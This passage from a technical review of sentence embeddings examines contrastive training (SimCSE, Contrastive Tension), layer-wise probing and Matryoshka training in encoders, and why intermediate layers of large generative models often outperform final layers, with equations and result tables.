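$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(s_i,\,s_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(s_i,\,s_j^+)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner out of the $N$ candidates, and the temperature $\tau$, a constant, controls how much small differences between cosines count. Suppose $N = 2$ and $\tau = 0.05$, and a sentence has a cosine of 0.90 with its partner and 0.85 with the other candidate. The fraction is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the wrong candidate's cosine to 0.60, the loss falls to about 0.002.

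Adding the same amount to every cosine would change neither the contrastive loss nor a Spearman correlation. The loss therefore trains something close to what the benchmark measures, which is whether the right sentences are more similar than the wrong ones.

The unsupervised version of SimCSE uses each sentence as its own partner by running it through the network twice with dropout, a standard training technique that sets a random 10% of values to zero, so the two vectors differ slightly. On the STS-B development set, *SimCSE* reports 82.5 with ordinary dropout, 71.1 with none, and 43.6 when both passes drop the same values. Making the partner by deleting one word instead gives 75.9.

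The supervised version takes its pairs from natural language inference (NLI) datasets. For each sentence, people wrote one sentence that must be true if the original is true, and another that must be false. Training uses the first as the original's partner and the second as an extra wrong candidate.

SimCSE uses the final layer's [CLS] vector. In frozen BERT, this vector averages 29.19 over seven similarity datasets. After SimCSE training of BERT-base, it averages 76.3 when the training uses no labels and 81.6 when it uses the NLI pairs. Both scores exceed the 61.95 average of Hosseini and colleagues' best mixtures of frozen layers.

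The loss also makes the vectors less anisotropic. With vectors of length 1 and a very large batch, the part of the loss that pushes sentences apart is, by the derivation in *SimCSE*, at least

$$\frac{1}{\tau m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_i\cdot s_j = \frac{1}{\tau}\left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i\right\rVert^2$$

for a collection of $m$ sentences. The right-hand side is large when all the vectors point the same way, so the loss cannot become small until they spread out. *SimCSE* compares this with corrections such as whitening. But spreading the vectors is not enough by itself. The two failed dropout settings spread them as well, and in doing so moved apart sentences that people rate as nearly equivalent.

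Contrastive Tension, the method of Carlsson and colleagues, uses two copies of the same pretrained network, $f_1$ and $f_2$, which start with identical weights and then train separately. For sentences $a$ and $b$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss is

$$z = f_1(a)\cdot f_2(b), \qquad L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(z) & \text{if } a = b\\ -\log \sigma(1-z) & \text{if } a \neq b\end{cases}$$

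The usual logistic loss has $\sigma(-z)$ in the lower line, so the extra 1 only shifts the point where a pair of different sentences starts to incur a substantial loss. Each sentence is paired once with itself and seven times with a random other sentence from Wikipedia. The two copies of the model must agree on identical sentences while separating different ones, which is the tension in the method's name. Unlike SimCSE, the method averages the final layer's token vectors, and it uses the plain dot product, which also depends on the vectors' lengths.

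### Layer curves before and after training

Carlsson and colleagues measured every layer of BERT and XLNet on STS-B throughout training. The scores changed mainly in the later layers of both models, even though XLNet's final layer started far below BERT's. They attribute this to the low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small. The network's structure may explain why small changes would show most in the later layers. Layer 12 reflects the accumulated changes in all twelve blocks, while layer 1 reflects the changes in only one.

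The next table gives final-layer scores on STS-B before and after training. It includes Sentence-BERT, the supervised counterpart, which Reimers and Gurevych trained on NLI data. During training, a small classifier receives the final-layer embeddings of two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, so the loss is not contrastive.

| Model | Untrained | Contrastive Tension | Sentence-BERT |
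|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 56.77 | 78.56 | 76.19 |
| BERT-base | 47.29 | 76.32 | 76.98 |
| BERT-large | 47.00 | 78.99 | 79.19 |

Training without labels does about as well as training on several hundred thousand labelled pairs. On the yearly datasets from 2012 to 2016, BERT-base trained without labels averages 73.29, against 70.90 for Sentence-BERT, which is trained with them. BERT-large scores highest after either kind of training, even though its final layer scores lowest in the table before either, so that low score doesn't show that the larger network represents sentences less well.

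The figure of 76.32 is somewhat high for BERT-base. Five models that Carlsson and colleagues trained in the same way averaged 73.75. Over ten runs, individual networks averaged between 69.71 and 74.97 on the yearly datasets. Sentence-BERT's scores may also be slightly too high, because its published training code keeps whichever version does best on the STS-B validation pairs. Carlsson and colleagues could not tell whether the published results depended on this.

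The loss matters as well as the data. Supervised SimCSE is trained on the same kind of NLI sentences as Sentence-BERT, but its BERT-base model scores 84.25 on STS-B, seven points higher.

### Does training add meaning or rearrange it?

Contrastive Tension trains a model to tell a sentence from random others, without any information about which different sentences are similar. Carlsson and colleagues argue that this task involves no semantics. They think pretraining has already taught the network what it needs, and the new loss only realigns the final layer so that its vectors separate sentences properly. They add that the method learns nothing useful when it starts from random weights.

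In one experiment, they tested the argument by training on meaningless sequences of 20 to 75 tokens, drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The table gives the average STS-B score of five models for each kind of text.

| Model | Untrained | Wikipedia | Books | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 56.77 | 77.55 | 76.12 | 62.85 |
| BERT-base | 47.29 | 73.75 | 70.95 | 52.42 |
| BERT-large | 47.00 | 78.00 | 72.51 | 23.67 |

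Carlsson and colleagues count the improvement from random tokens in the two smaller models as support for realignment, but the support is limited. Random tokens produce only 29% of the Wikipedia gain in DistilBERT and 19% in BERT-base, so most of the gain depends on real sentences. In BERT-large, random tokens halve the score. Realignment could still be the explanation, since the program may need real text to find the directions in which real sentences differ, but the random-text runs cannot settle the question.

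On BERT-base's final layer, Contrastive Tension raises the Pearson correlation with human scores on STS-B from 47.91 to 77.87 when cosine measures similarity, and from 65.40 to 73.69 when a trained regressor predicts it. The cosine gains 30 points and the regressor eight, so much of the improvement comes from letting the cosine capture information that a regressor could already use. The regressor's gain suggests that some information also became easier to extract, though a regressor's score is not an upper limit on what a vector contains.

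The advantage also disappears when BERT gets labelled training data. After fine-tuning on the STS-B training pairs, BERT-base scores 84.99 without earlier contrastive training and 84.92 with it.

A study of untrained models shows how far a single linear transformation can go. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, left the network frozen and learned a matrix $M$ for each layer that makes distances match human judgements. For two sentences with vectors $s_i$ and $s_j$ and a human difference rating $d_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, they minimised

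$$\left(\lVert M s_i - M s_j\rVert - d_{ij}\right)^2$$

on the STS-B training pairs. The matrix reduces each vector to a chosen number of entries. The table shows Spearman correlations on the test pairs for three 24-layer encoders, with the original vectors and with 64 entries. The study reports even-numbered layers.

| Model | Layer 2, original | Layer 2, projected | Final layer, original | Final layer, projected | Best layer, projected |
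|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large cased | 57 | 67 | 58 | 71 | 71 (layers 22 and 24) |
| RoBERTa-large | 53 | 66 | 47 | 72 | 77 (layers 18 to 22) |
| ELECTRA-large | 57 | 69 | 23 | 49 | 73 (layers 8 and 10) |

In BERT and RoBERTa, the upper layers gain more from the projection than layer 2 does. The best layer stays in the upper half of the network, but its lead over layer 2 grows from 1 point to 4 in BERT and from 5 points to 11 in RoBERTa. The upper layers must already have held more of the information people use to judge similarity than the original distances reflected. ELECTRA's final layer stays far behind its earlier ones, as it did when Rep and colleagues fine-tuned the network at each depth. The projection is linear, so it cannot restore information that ELECTRA's last layers have lost or made hard to reach.

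This experiment used labelled pairs, so it shows what can be extracted from a frozen layer but not how contrastive training changes that layer. Still, its results and the regressor scores together support realignment as the better explanation for most of the improvement in BERT.

### The price in other information

Training that adapts the final layer to one purpose may make it worse for others. Carlsson and colleagues tested this with the ten probing tasks that Jawahar and colleagues used on BERT's layers. Contrastive Tension lowers the average accuracy of BERT-base's final layer from 73.77 to 72.86. NLI training lowers it to 66.29 by the published average, although the ten published scores average 66.75. The table shows some of the tasks.

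| What the probe predicts | Untrained | Contrastive Tension | NLI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of particular words | 61.20 | 80.69 | 58.65 |
| Sentence length | 81.99 | 77.68 | 72.12 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 77.63 | 68.32 | 60.50 |
| Disturbed word order | 88.76 | 85.70 | 76.02 |
| Tense | 88.23 | 88.03 | 86.81 |
| Swapped clauses around "and" or "but" | 69.94 | 64.97 | 63.78 |

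Contrastive Tension lowers the average only slightly, because accuracy on word presence rises by 19 points while the other nine tasks fall by 3.2 points on average. The training task explains this pattern, since two random Wikipedia sentences rarely contain the same words. A vector that records which words occur is therefore enough to tell them apart, and sentence structure adds little.

Part of the gain on STS-B may come from the final layer representing individual words more clearly. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius scored 69.8 on STS-B using random token vectors, which carry no meaning, and giving common words less weight. Contrastive Tension's 76.32 is 6.5 points above that baseline, but 29 points above the same layer before contrastive training. Supervised SimCSE scores 14 points above the baseline, so labelled pairs that share meaning but fewer words seem to teach the model more than word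 matching.

Trained sentence encoders also give some words more weight than others. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, found that two sentences get similar vectors mainly when they have the same nouns as participants. Shared verbs, long descriptions and adjuncts, such as phrases of time or place, matter less, and the nouns' roles are largely irrelevant. A sentence about a dog chasing a cat would therefore get a vector similar to that of one about a cat chasing a dog.

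The losses on probing tasks hardly carry over to practical classification. The average score on the SentEval toolkit's standard tasks is 79.44 for BERT-base without further training, 79.59 after Contrastive Tension and 80.97 after NLI training. When the whole network is fine-tuned on the GLUE collection of language tasks, the model without further training scores slightly higher, at 78.8 against 77.0 for Contrastive Tension.

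### Training several layers at once

Averaging layers from both ends of the network easily improves a pretrained encoder, but contrastive training removes this advantage. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Judge a Language Model by Its Last Layer*, trained supervised SimCSE on BERT-base with several pooling rules and tested each on STS-B. Averaging the tokens of the last layer gave 84.84, and averaging the first and last layers gave 84.76. In frozen BERT-base, the same kind of averaging had raised the score by about 13 points.

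Their own method lets the model learn how much to use each layer. For layer $i$, it compares the [CLS] vector $c_i$ with the average token vector $a_i$ through two learned matrices, $W_q$ and $W_k$, and turns the results into weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{(W_q c_i)\cdot(W_k a_i)}{\sum_j (W_q c_j)\cdot(W_k a_j)}$$

The model takes a weighted combination of its layers' outputs, appends the final [CLS] vector, and passes the result through a small network to produce the sentence embedding. The contrastive loss is computed on this embedding, so its gradient reaches every layer directly as well as through the final layer.

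On STS-B, the supervised score rises from 84.34 with the final [CLS] vector to 86.76 with layers mixed, but the other six similarity datasets improve by only 0.4 points on average. Without labels, the average over all seven rises from 76.10 to 76.90. These gains are small compared with the effect of contrastive training itself, and they may not come from mixing layers. Oh and colleagues also removed the extra pooling network after training and searched for duplicate questions using only the final [CLS] vector. This scored 64.32, against 63.48 for a model trained in the ordinary way, so sending the loss to several layers improved the final layer, at least in this test.

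Another reason to train earlier layers is to use them on their own, since a program that stops at layer 3 avoids the computation above it. *Matryoshka* training originally applied this idea to vector length. *2D Matryoshka Training for Information Retrieval* (2024) explains that the original method cuts the final layer's embedding to several lengths, keeping only the first entries, and applies the loss to each so that the short versions also work as embeddings. The two-dimensional method also applies the loss at shallower layers, so users can cut both the network and the vector. It has two versions with different designs.

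*2D Matryoshka Sentence Embeddings* (2024) compares 2D Matryoshka training with ordinary Matryoshka training and with AnglE, which trains only the final layer's full embedding. The table shows each method's average score on seven similarity datasets, using embeddings from layer 3.

| Entries kept | AnglE | Ordinary Matryoshka | Two-dimensional Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.34 | 38.14 | 63.74 |
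| 16 | 44.40 | 45.15 | 68.44 |
| 32 | 47.46 | 48.91 | 70.90 |

Ordinary training leaves layer 3 with poor embeddings, even though the first three blocks train along with the rest. Adding a loss at shallow layers raises layer 3's similarity score by more than 20 points, so three blocks are enough for fairly good scores if they are trained for the task. A low score for an early layer in an embedding model shows that the layer wasn't trained to produce embeddings, and is weak evidence of what a network of that depth could do.

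### Layer profiles of current embedding models

The leading embedding models of 2026 are mostly built from generative models with billions of parameters rather than from BERT. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) includes two of them in its layer-by-layer tests, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a 12-billion-parameter KaLM model built on Gemma 3. The researchers scored embeddings from each layer on MTEB tasks, including STS-B, SICK-R and two other similarity datasets.

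On similarity, classification and retrieval, both models' scores improve little or not at all through the middle layers, then rise sharply and peak in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. The final layer is therefore a reasonable default for these models, but a user with validation data could gain from testing the layers just below it.

Some of the late rise comes from the pooling rule. Rizwan and colleagues used the last token's vector for the embedding models, which were trained that way, and the average of all token vectors for the generative models. The last token's score has to build up block by block, like that of BERT's [CLS] vector, and averaging over tokens would probably flatten the lower part of the curve.

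The best layer of an embedding model depends on whether a program compares its vectors directly or trains a classifier on them. Contrastive training improves cosine similarities mainly near the top of the network, but a classifier can use early layers whose cosine similarities are poor. This may explain why Batra and colleagues' sentence-embedding models, tested with mean pooling and a classification probe, usually did best in the first third of the network rather than near the top.

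*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) examines 31 models on the texts of 30 MTEB tasks. Thirteen are embedding models built on encoders, twelve are embedding models built on decoders, and six are generative models without embedding training. The study measures, in three ways, how the arrangement of the texts' representations changes from layer to layer, but it does not score each layer on the tasks.

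The first measure follows the main directions in which a layer's vectors vary. For each model and task, it keeps as many directions as explain 95% of the variance in the final layer. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the angles between the directions of layers $a$ and $b$, the distance between the layers is

$$d_{a,b} = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_r^2}$$

The speed of change is the distance between neighbouring layers. Three consecutive layers form a triangle whose sides are the distances between them, and the curvature of the path through them is $4A/(d_{l,l+1}\,d_{l+1,l+2}\,d_{l,l+2})$, where $A$ is the triangle's area. The curvature is zero if the path is straight and grows as the path bends.

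Neighbourhood retention compares each text's 20 nearest neighbours at two adjacent layers, for up to 500 texts. It is the number of neighbours the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. If 15 of the 20 stay the same, the value is 15/25, or 0.6.

The remaining measure compares each layer with the final one. It links texts that are close together, treats each connected set of texts as a group, and computes how well a text's group at that layer predicts its group at the final layer. It repeats this, allowing longer links each time, and adds up the results.

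| Type of model | Models | Relative depth of highest curvature | Change in retention, early to late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder embedding models | 13 | 0.56 | +0.015 |
| Decoder embedding models | 12 | 0.89 | +0.144 |
| Generative models | 6 | 0.78 | +0.121 |

On average, text representations in encoder embedding models change direction most sharply around the middle layers, and each text's neighbours are about as stable in the last third of the layers as in the first. In decoder embedding models, the sharpest change comes near the top, and each text's neighbours become more stable towards the final layers.

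The division is less clean in individual models than in the averages. Among the encoders, the point of highest curvature ranges from a relative depth of 0.08 in E5-large to 0.99 in a Snowflake model. E5-large and BGE-large both use the BERT-large architecture, but their values are 0.08 and 0.84, so the difference must come from training. Eight of the twelve decoder embedding models build on Mistral-7B, and all eight have their highest curvature at about 0.87, compared with 0.86 for Mistral-7B without embedding training. These eight models therefore largely inherit the late peak in curvature, and contrastive training hardly moves it.

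None of the three measures shows whether a change is an improvement. A sharp bend could make the embeddings better or worse, and agreement with the final layer indicates quality only if the final layer is good. The measures are somewhat useful for comparing whole models, though. Models whose main directions move further between layer 0 and the final layer tend to score higher on MTEB. The Spearman correlation averages 0.64 across the tasks and is 0.56 on STS-B.

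A separate experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to testing what the late blocks contribute. They skipped some of a model's blocks without retraining it, always keeping the first three and last three, and recorded the relative change in its score. The table shows the percentage change on STS-B after skipping 20% of the other blocks.

| Embedding model | Built on | Deepest blocks skipped | Random blocks skipped |
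|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | encoder | −6.8 | −6.1 |
| E5-large | encoder | −26.8 | −1.6 |
| Nemotron-Embed-1B | decoder | −9.9 | −12.2 |
| LLM2Vec-Mistral-7B | decoder | +9.9 | +0.9 |

The late blocks matter far more than other blocks in E5-large and about as much as others in BGE-base and Nemotron, but they lower the score in LLM2Vec. A drop in score after skipping a block does not prove that the block produced the missing information, because skipping it gives the blocks above it unfamiliar input. A gain is easier to interpret. Skipping the late blocks in LLM2Vec raises the score on a financial retrieval task by 34%, which suggests that some of them are still better suited to generating text than to comparing texts.

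## Middle and final layers in large generative models

Generative models such as Llama and Qwen learn to predict the next token, and their final hidden states suit that task better than comparing sentences. On STS-B, with frozen weights and averaged token vectors, their best single layer scores 11 to 25 points higher than their final layer. A widely cited 2025 study places the best layer near the middle of the network, but a 2026 study of newer models found a dip in the middle and the highest scores in the last few layers. The best layer also depends on the input. When a prompt asks the model to sum up the sentence in one word, the layers just below the final one score highest, and even the final layer can score higher than any layer of the same model does without a prompt.

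### How much the final layer loses

Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, averaged the token vectors at every layer of four generative models, including layer 0, and compared the cosines with human scores. These are their results on STS-B:

| Model | Blocks | Final layer | Best layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
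| Pythia-410M | 24 | 39.12 | 53.53 | 14.41 |
| Gemma2-2B | 26 | 36.82 | 52.97 | 16.15 |
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 45.63 | 56.51 | 10.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 29.26 | 54.20 | 24.94 |

On eight similarity datasets, an earlier layer beat the final one in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-8B on STS 2012, where the final layer performed best.

These scores are all low. All four final layers score below the 46.5 that Stankevičius and Lukoševičius got with random token vectors, which capture only shared words. The best layers, at 53 to 57, are about level with the 54.2 they got with BERT's fixed token vectors, which use no context. The comparison is rough because the models split text into tokens differently, but choosing the best layer seems to bring a model with eight billion parameters only to the level of averaged word vectors.

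*LLM-based Embeddings* illustrates the problem with the final layer using two sentences. One ends with a chief executive saying that a merger deal was done, the other with a surgeon saying that a procedure was done. Just before the last word, both contexts make "done" or a close synonym likely, and training optimizes the final hidden state only to predict that word. The two hidden states can therefore be close even though the sentences have little in common. The same training objective applies at every position, so an average of final hidden states should partly resemble an average of predicted next words.

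### The best layer over 32 tasks

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compares layers across more kinds of task and architecture. It tests the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, a state-space model, which replaces attention with a running state updated at each token. It also tests LLM2Vec, embedding models made from Llama 3 by letting attention run in both directions and adding contrastive training. The paper uses 32 English tasks from MTEB: ten classification, nine similarity, six clustering, four reranking, and three that involve deciding whether two texts match.

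In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) had reported averages for three models, whose gains were at the lower end of that range. Using the best layer instead of the last raised the average score from 49.8 to 53.3 for Pythia-410M, from 46.9 to 50.9 for Mamba-130M, and from 64.7 to 66.8 for LLM2Vec.

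An average over these tasks cannot show which layer performs best on sentence similarity. The nine similarity datasets make up just over a quarter of the average, and the classification tasks train a classifier on the vectors instead of comparing them by cosine.

### Compression as an explanation

Skean and colleagues attribute the strength of the middle layers to compression, which they measure with entropy. Let the rows of a matrix $Z$ be the hidden states of one text's tokens at one layer, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K = ZZ^\top$. Each eigenvalue is the squared length of the token vectors along one direction, added up over all tokens. The entropy of order $\alpha$ is

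$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\left(\sum_i p_i^\alpha\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Skean and colleagues mostly use the limit $\alpha \to 1$, which is the familiar Shannon entropy:

$$S_1(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Low entropy means that the token vectors of a text occupy few directions. For example, if a text has four tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, each of four directions has a share of 1/4, and the entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.39$, the highest possible value for four tokens. If two of the vectors point in one direction and the other two in a perpendicular direction, the shares are 1/2 and 1/2, and the entropy falls to 0.69. If all four vectors are identical, one direction has a share of 1, and the entropy is 0.

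In Pythia-410M, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the output. Layers with lower entropy also tend to have higher MTEB scores. Skean and colleagues infer that the middle layers filter out noise while keeping the information useful for the tasks. They also report that the drop is deeper in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 14 million to a billion parameters, and that the entropy of the middle layers falls steadily during training.

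Those trends show that the dip is systematic, but not that it improves embeddings. The link between entropy and scores comes from comparing the layers of one small model, and many other properties also vary across those layers. Some of them tracked the scores more closely than entropy did, including how sharply the path through successive token vectors bends and how little an embedding changes when the text contains typos.

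Evidence from a second benchmark is weaker still. In the 2024 paper, Skean and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of most of Llama3-8B's layers and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They found no such relationship in Mamba2-8B, but that model answered only 26.76% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so there was almost no above-chance performance for entropy to correlate with.

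One of the theorems in *Layer by Layer* even favours high entropy. For $N$ texts $X$ with embeddings $Z$, it states that

$$\log N - \text{InfoNCE} \le I(X;Z) \le H(Z),$$

where InfoNCE is a contrastive loss of the kind that SimCSE uses, $I$ is mutual information, and $H$ is the entropy of the embeddings over the whole collection, with one vector per text. The loss can be low only if $H(Z)$ is high, because the embeddings of different texts must spread out. The entropy that dips in Pythia is a different quantity, computed over the tokens within one text, but a further theorem connects the two. Under simplifying assumptions, very low entropy within each text slows the growth of entropy across texts. Skean and colleagues therefore describe the best layers as a balance between compressing too little and too much. The theorems do not predict the depth at which that balance occurs.

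### A dip at mid-depth in Llama and Gemma

Rizwan and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer test on pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, using a smaller set of MTEB tasks. Scores on similarity, classification, retrieval and matching pairs of texts improved from the early layers towards the middle, fell around a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.6, and then recovered. They peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. Reranking scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering scores rose unevenly.

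The dip occurs where entropy is lowest and just starting to rise. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that good embeddings form as the vectors spread out again, and that the most compressed layers are not the most meaningful.

They also measured how well each layer preserves the identity of the input token. For a hidden state $h$ at layer $l$, their probe computes

$$z = W_l h + b_l$$

and then the cosine between $z$ and the model's input vector for each token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts $W_l$ and $b_l$ so that the right token gets the highest score. $W_l$ starts as the identity matrix, and a small penalty keeps it close to that. The probe thus tests whether a hidden state still resembles its input token after a modest linear correction.

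Token identity was easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest to recover around the middle. It became partly recoverable again in later layers, then less so near the output. In the small next-word model that Voita and colleagues trained, however, information about the current token only fell with depth. Similarity scores fall at roughly the depth where token identity is hardest to recover, whereas they should rise there if the middle layers discarded word identity to encode meaning.

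A test on individual words had a similar result. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma 3 12B to identify which of 1,000 common dictionary senses a word has in its sentence. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and then partly recovered, but the later layers never did better than the early ones. The researchers suggest that upper layers increasingly represent the whole sequence and keep less detail about single tokens.

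### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies found that the final layer is usually not the best, but they differ on the layers around the middle. Part of that difference may come from what each study averaged. The overall curve of Skean and colleagues includes ten clustering and reranking tasks, the two kinds on which Rizwan and colleagues saw no dip. The other 22 tasks are of kinds that did show a dip, so including those ten could make a dip shallower but probably would not remove it.

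Pooling is also unlikely to explain much, because *Layer by Layer* averages the token vectors wherever a measure requires one vector per text, and Rizwan and colleagues do the same for models without embedding training.

The choice of models is a better explanation. Much of the detailed evidence in *Layer by Layer* comes from Pythia-410M, while Rizwan and colleagues tested models with billions of parameters from other families. Other studies also found different curves in different models. In the paraphrase test by Acevedo and colleagues, for example, Gemma3-12b peaked much earlier than DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-7b. The best depth may vary between model families, so both studies could be right about the models they tested.

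Their claims about entropy are harder to reconcile, because each study presents its claim as a general account. Low entropy goes with high scores in Pythia-410M but with weak scores in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. KaLM, an embedding model built on Gemma 3, weakens the link further. Its attention runs in both directions and its entropy stays roughly constant, yet it has a similar weak region in the middle, although in embedding models this region is more a plateau than a drop. LLM2Vec also weakens the link. According to Skean and colleagues, the version trained without labels has higher entropy than the original Llama 3 and the version trained with labels has lower entropy, yet both are less sensitive than the original to small changes in the text.

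### What the entropy dip measures

The dip may have little to do with meaning. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a single token, the marker that many models place at the start of every text. In the middle layers, this marker's vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the other tokens' vectors.

In the four-token example, suppose that all four vectors are perpendicular, but the first has length 10 and the other three have length 1. The eigenvalues are then 100, 1, 1 and 1, so one direction has a share of 100/103. The entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.16, even though the other three vectors differ from each other as much as before.

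Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version. Let $c$ be the squared length of the start marker's vector divided by the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. Let $a$, between 0 and 1, measure how far the other vectors point along the same line as the marker's. The largest share then satisfies

$$p_1 \ge \frac{c + a}{c + 1}.$$

When $c$ is very large, $p_1$ is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0, whatever the other tokens look like. In the example, $c = 100/3$ and $a = 0$, which gives $p_1 \ge 0.97$.

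They confirmed the cause in Llama3-8B by removing what the feed-forward network adds to the marker's vector at the block where that vector grows. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. This fits an earlier finding by Skean and colleagues that the drop appears when a block adds its output to the existing hidden state.

The long vector could also distort sentence embeddings. Let $b$ be the marker's vector, which is nearly the same for every text, and let $u$ and $v$ be the sums of the remaining token vectors in two sentences, both perpendicular to $b$. Dividing by the number of tokens does not affect the cosine, so for a very long $b$

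$$\cos(b+u,\,b+v) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{2\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

Ranking sentence pairs by the Euclidean distance between their summed token vectors makes the results depend on sentence length. Suppose a 6-token sentence and an 18-token paraphrase have token vectors of length 1 that all point the same way. Their sums are 12 apart. If an unrelated 6-token sentence has token vectors of length 1 that all point in one perpendicular direction, its sum is only $\sqrt{72}$, or about 8.5, from that of the short sentence, so it wrongly ranks as the closer match.

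An experiment in *LLM-based Embeddings* fits this account. The researchers cut long documents in two and used the embedding of each opening to search for its continuation. When they averaged hidden states to make the embeddings, success was highest in the earliest layers, fell quickly, and only partly recovered. Success rose steadily with depth when they instead averaged value vectors, the vectors that a token passes to other tokens during attention.

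A model computes its value vectors from the hidden states of the layer below, first bringing every hidden state to a standard scale and then multiplying by a matrix:

$$v_n^{(l)} = \text{LN}\big(h_n^{(l-1)}\big)\,W_V^{(l)}$$

Value vectors therefore cannot contain information that the hidden states lack. The rescaling removes the difference in length, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that the start marker's value vector is close to zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the average. The weak middle layers in this experiment thus seem to hold useful information that averaged hidden states do not reveal.

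The start marker is unlikely to explain every dip, because Rizwan and colleagues also found the dip in classification, where a trained classifier can learn to ignore a constant vector. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues keep a version of the compression account, in which embedding tasks do best while the marker's vector is long, at relative depths of 0.2 to 0.85. That range includes both the mid-depth peak in *Layer by Layer* and the dip in Llama and Gemma, so it cannot be used to decide between them.

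### Whether left-to-right training is the cause

Skean and colleagues argue that autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of its input from the pieces before it, causes the compression in middle layers. Among text models, Pythia's entropy dips deeply in the middle layers, while BERT's stays high throughout. They also compared five image transformers, using a probe at each layer. AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, had an entropy dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers. The other four (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE) kept improving through the final layer.

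The image results are suggestive, but only one of the five models was autoregressive, and the models differ in more than the order of prediction. ViT learns from image labels and DINOv2 learns to match different views of the same image, so their training directly rewards a useful representation of the whole image. BEiT and MAE are closer to BERT because they reconstruct hidden patches. Their steady improvement across layers supports the argument, since it shows that predicting missing pieces doesn't necessarily weaken the last layers.

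Left-to-right training does not produce the entropy dip in every architecture. Mamba is the clearest counterexample, because it also learns by predicting the next token, but its entropy changes little with depth. Its best layer still beats its last by four points on average, so an earlier layer can outperform the last without an entropy dip. An earlier layer also outperforms the last in BERT, which was not trained left to right. KaLM is less informative on this point, because it started from Gemma 3, which learned from left to right before later training changed its attention.

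Left-to-right training probably contributes to the dip in transformers, where other tokens can direct spare attention to the start marker, but it does not explain in general why final layers make poor sentence embeddings. Training a model to make predictions about single tokens is a broader explanation, since BERT, Pythia and Mamba are all trained this way. However, BEiT and MAE show that such training does not always have this effect.

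### Learning to mix all layers

If several layers hold useful information, a program could learn to combine them. Ulanovski and colleagues first tried a weighted sum of the layers' averaged vectors, with one learned weight per layer. They then trained a graph neural network in which each layer is a node that exchanges information with its neighbours. Node $i$ starts with its layer's averaged vector $x_i$ and updates it by

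$$m_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} M(x_i, x_j), \qquad x_i' = U(x_i, m_i),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours and $M$ and $U$ are small trained functions. The average or sum of all the nodes' vectors becomes the sentence embedding.

One version connects every layer to every other. The other uses a Cayley graph, a regular graph from group theory in which each node has only four neighbours but information still reaches every node in a few steps. These graphs come in fixed sizes, so Pythia-410M's 25 sets of hidden states occupy part of a 48-node graph, and the remaining 23 nodes start as zeros.

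Ulanovski and colleagues froze the generative model and trained the added network on the STS-B training pairs to make its cosine similarities match the human scores. The table shows results on the test pairs.

| Model | Final layer | Weighted sum | Best single layer | All layers linked | Cayley graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 39.12 | 41.81 | 53.53 | 54.20 | 55.84 |
| Gemma2-2B | 36.82 | 40.52 | 52.97 | 62.86 | 61.62 |
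| Llama3-8B | 45.63 | 45.77 | 56.51 | 59.33 | 63.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.26 | 38.45 | 54.20 | 54.24 | 58.69 |

The better of the two graph networks beats the best single layer by 2 to 10 points. The weighted sum stays below the best single layer in every model and hardly improves on the final layer of Llama3-8B. Ulanovski and colleagues point out that a linear mixture cannot capture interactions between layers. This can't be the whole reason, because a weight of 1 on the best layer and 0 on the others would match that layer's score, but training did not produce those weights.

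Good weights may be hard to find when layers differ in vector length, since a layer with long vectors needs a very small weight. A single weight also scales all the entries of a layer together, so it cannot shrink only a dominant dimension, as the matrices in a graph network can. Some of the network's advantage may therefore come from rescaling dimensions, as in the linear projection that Nikolaev and Padó learned for single layers of BERT. However, more trainable weights alone do not guarantee a gain, since a small network trained on the final layer of Pythia-410M lowered its score from 39.12 to 25.54.

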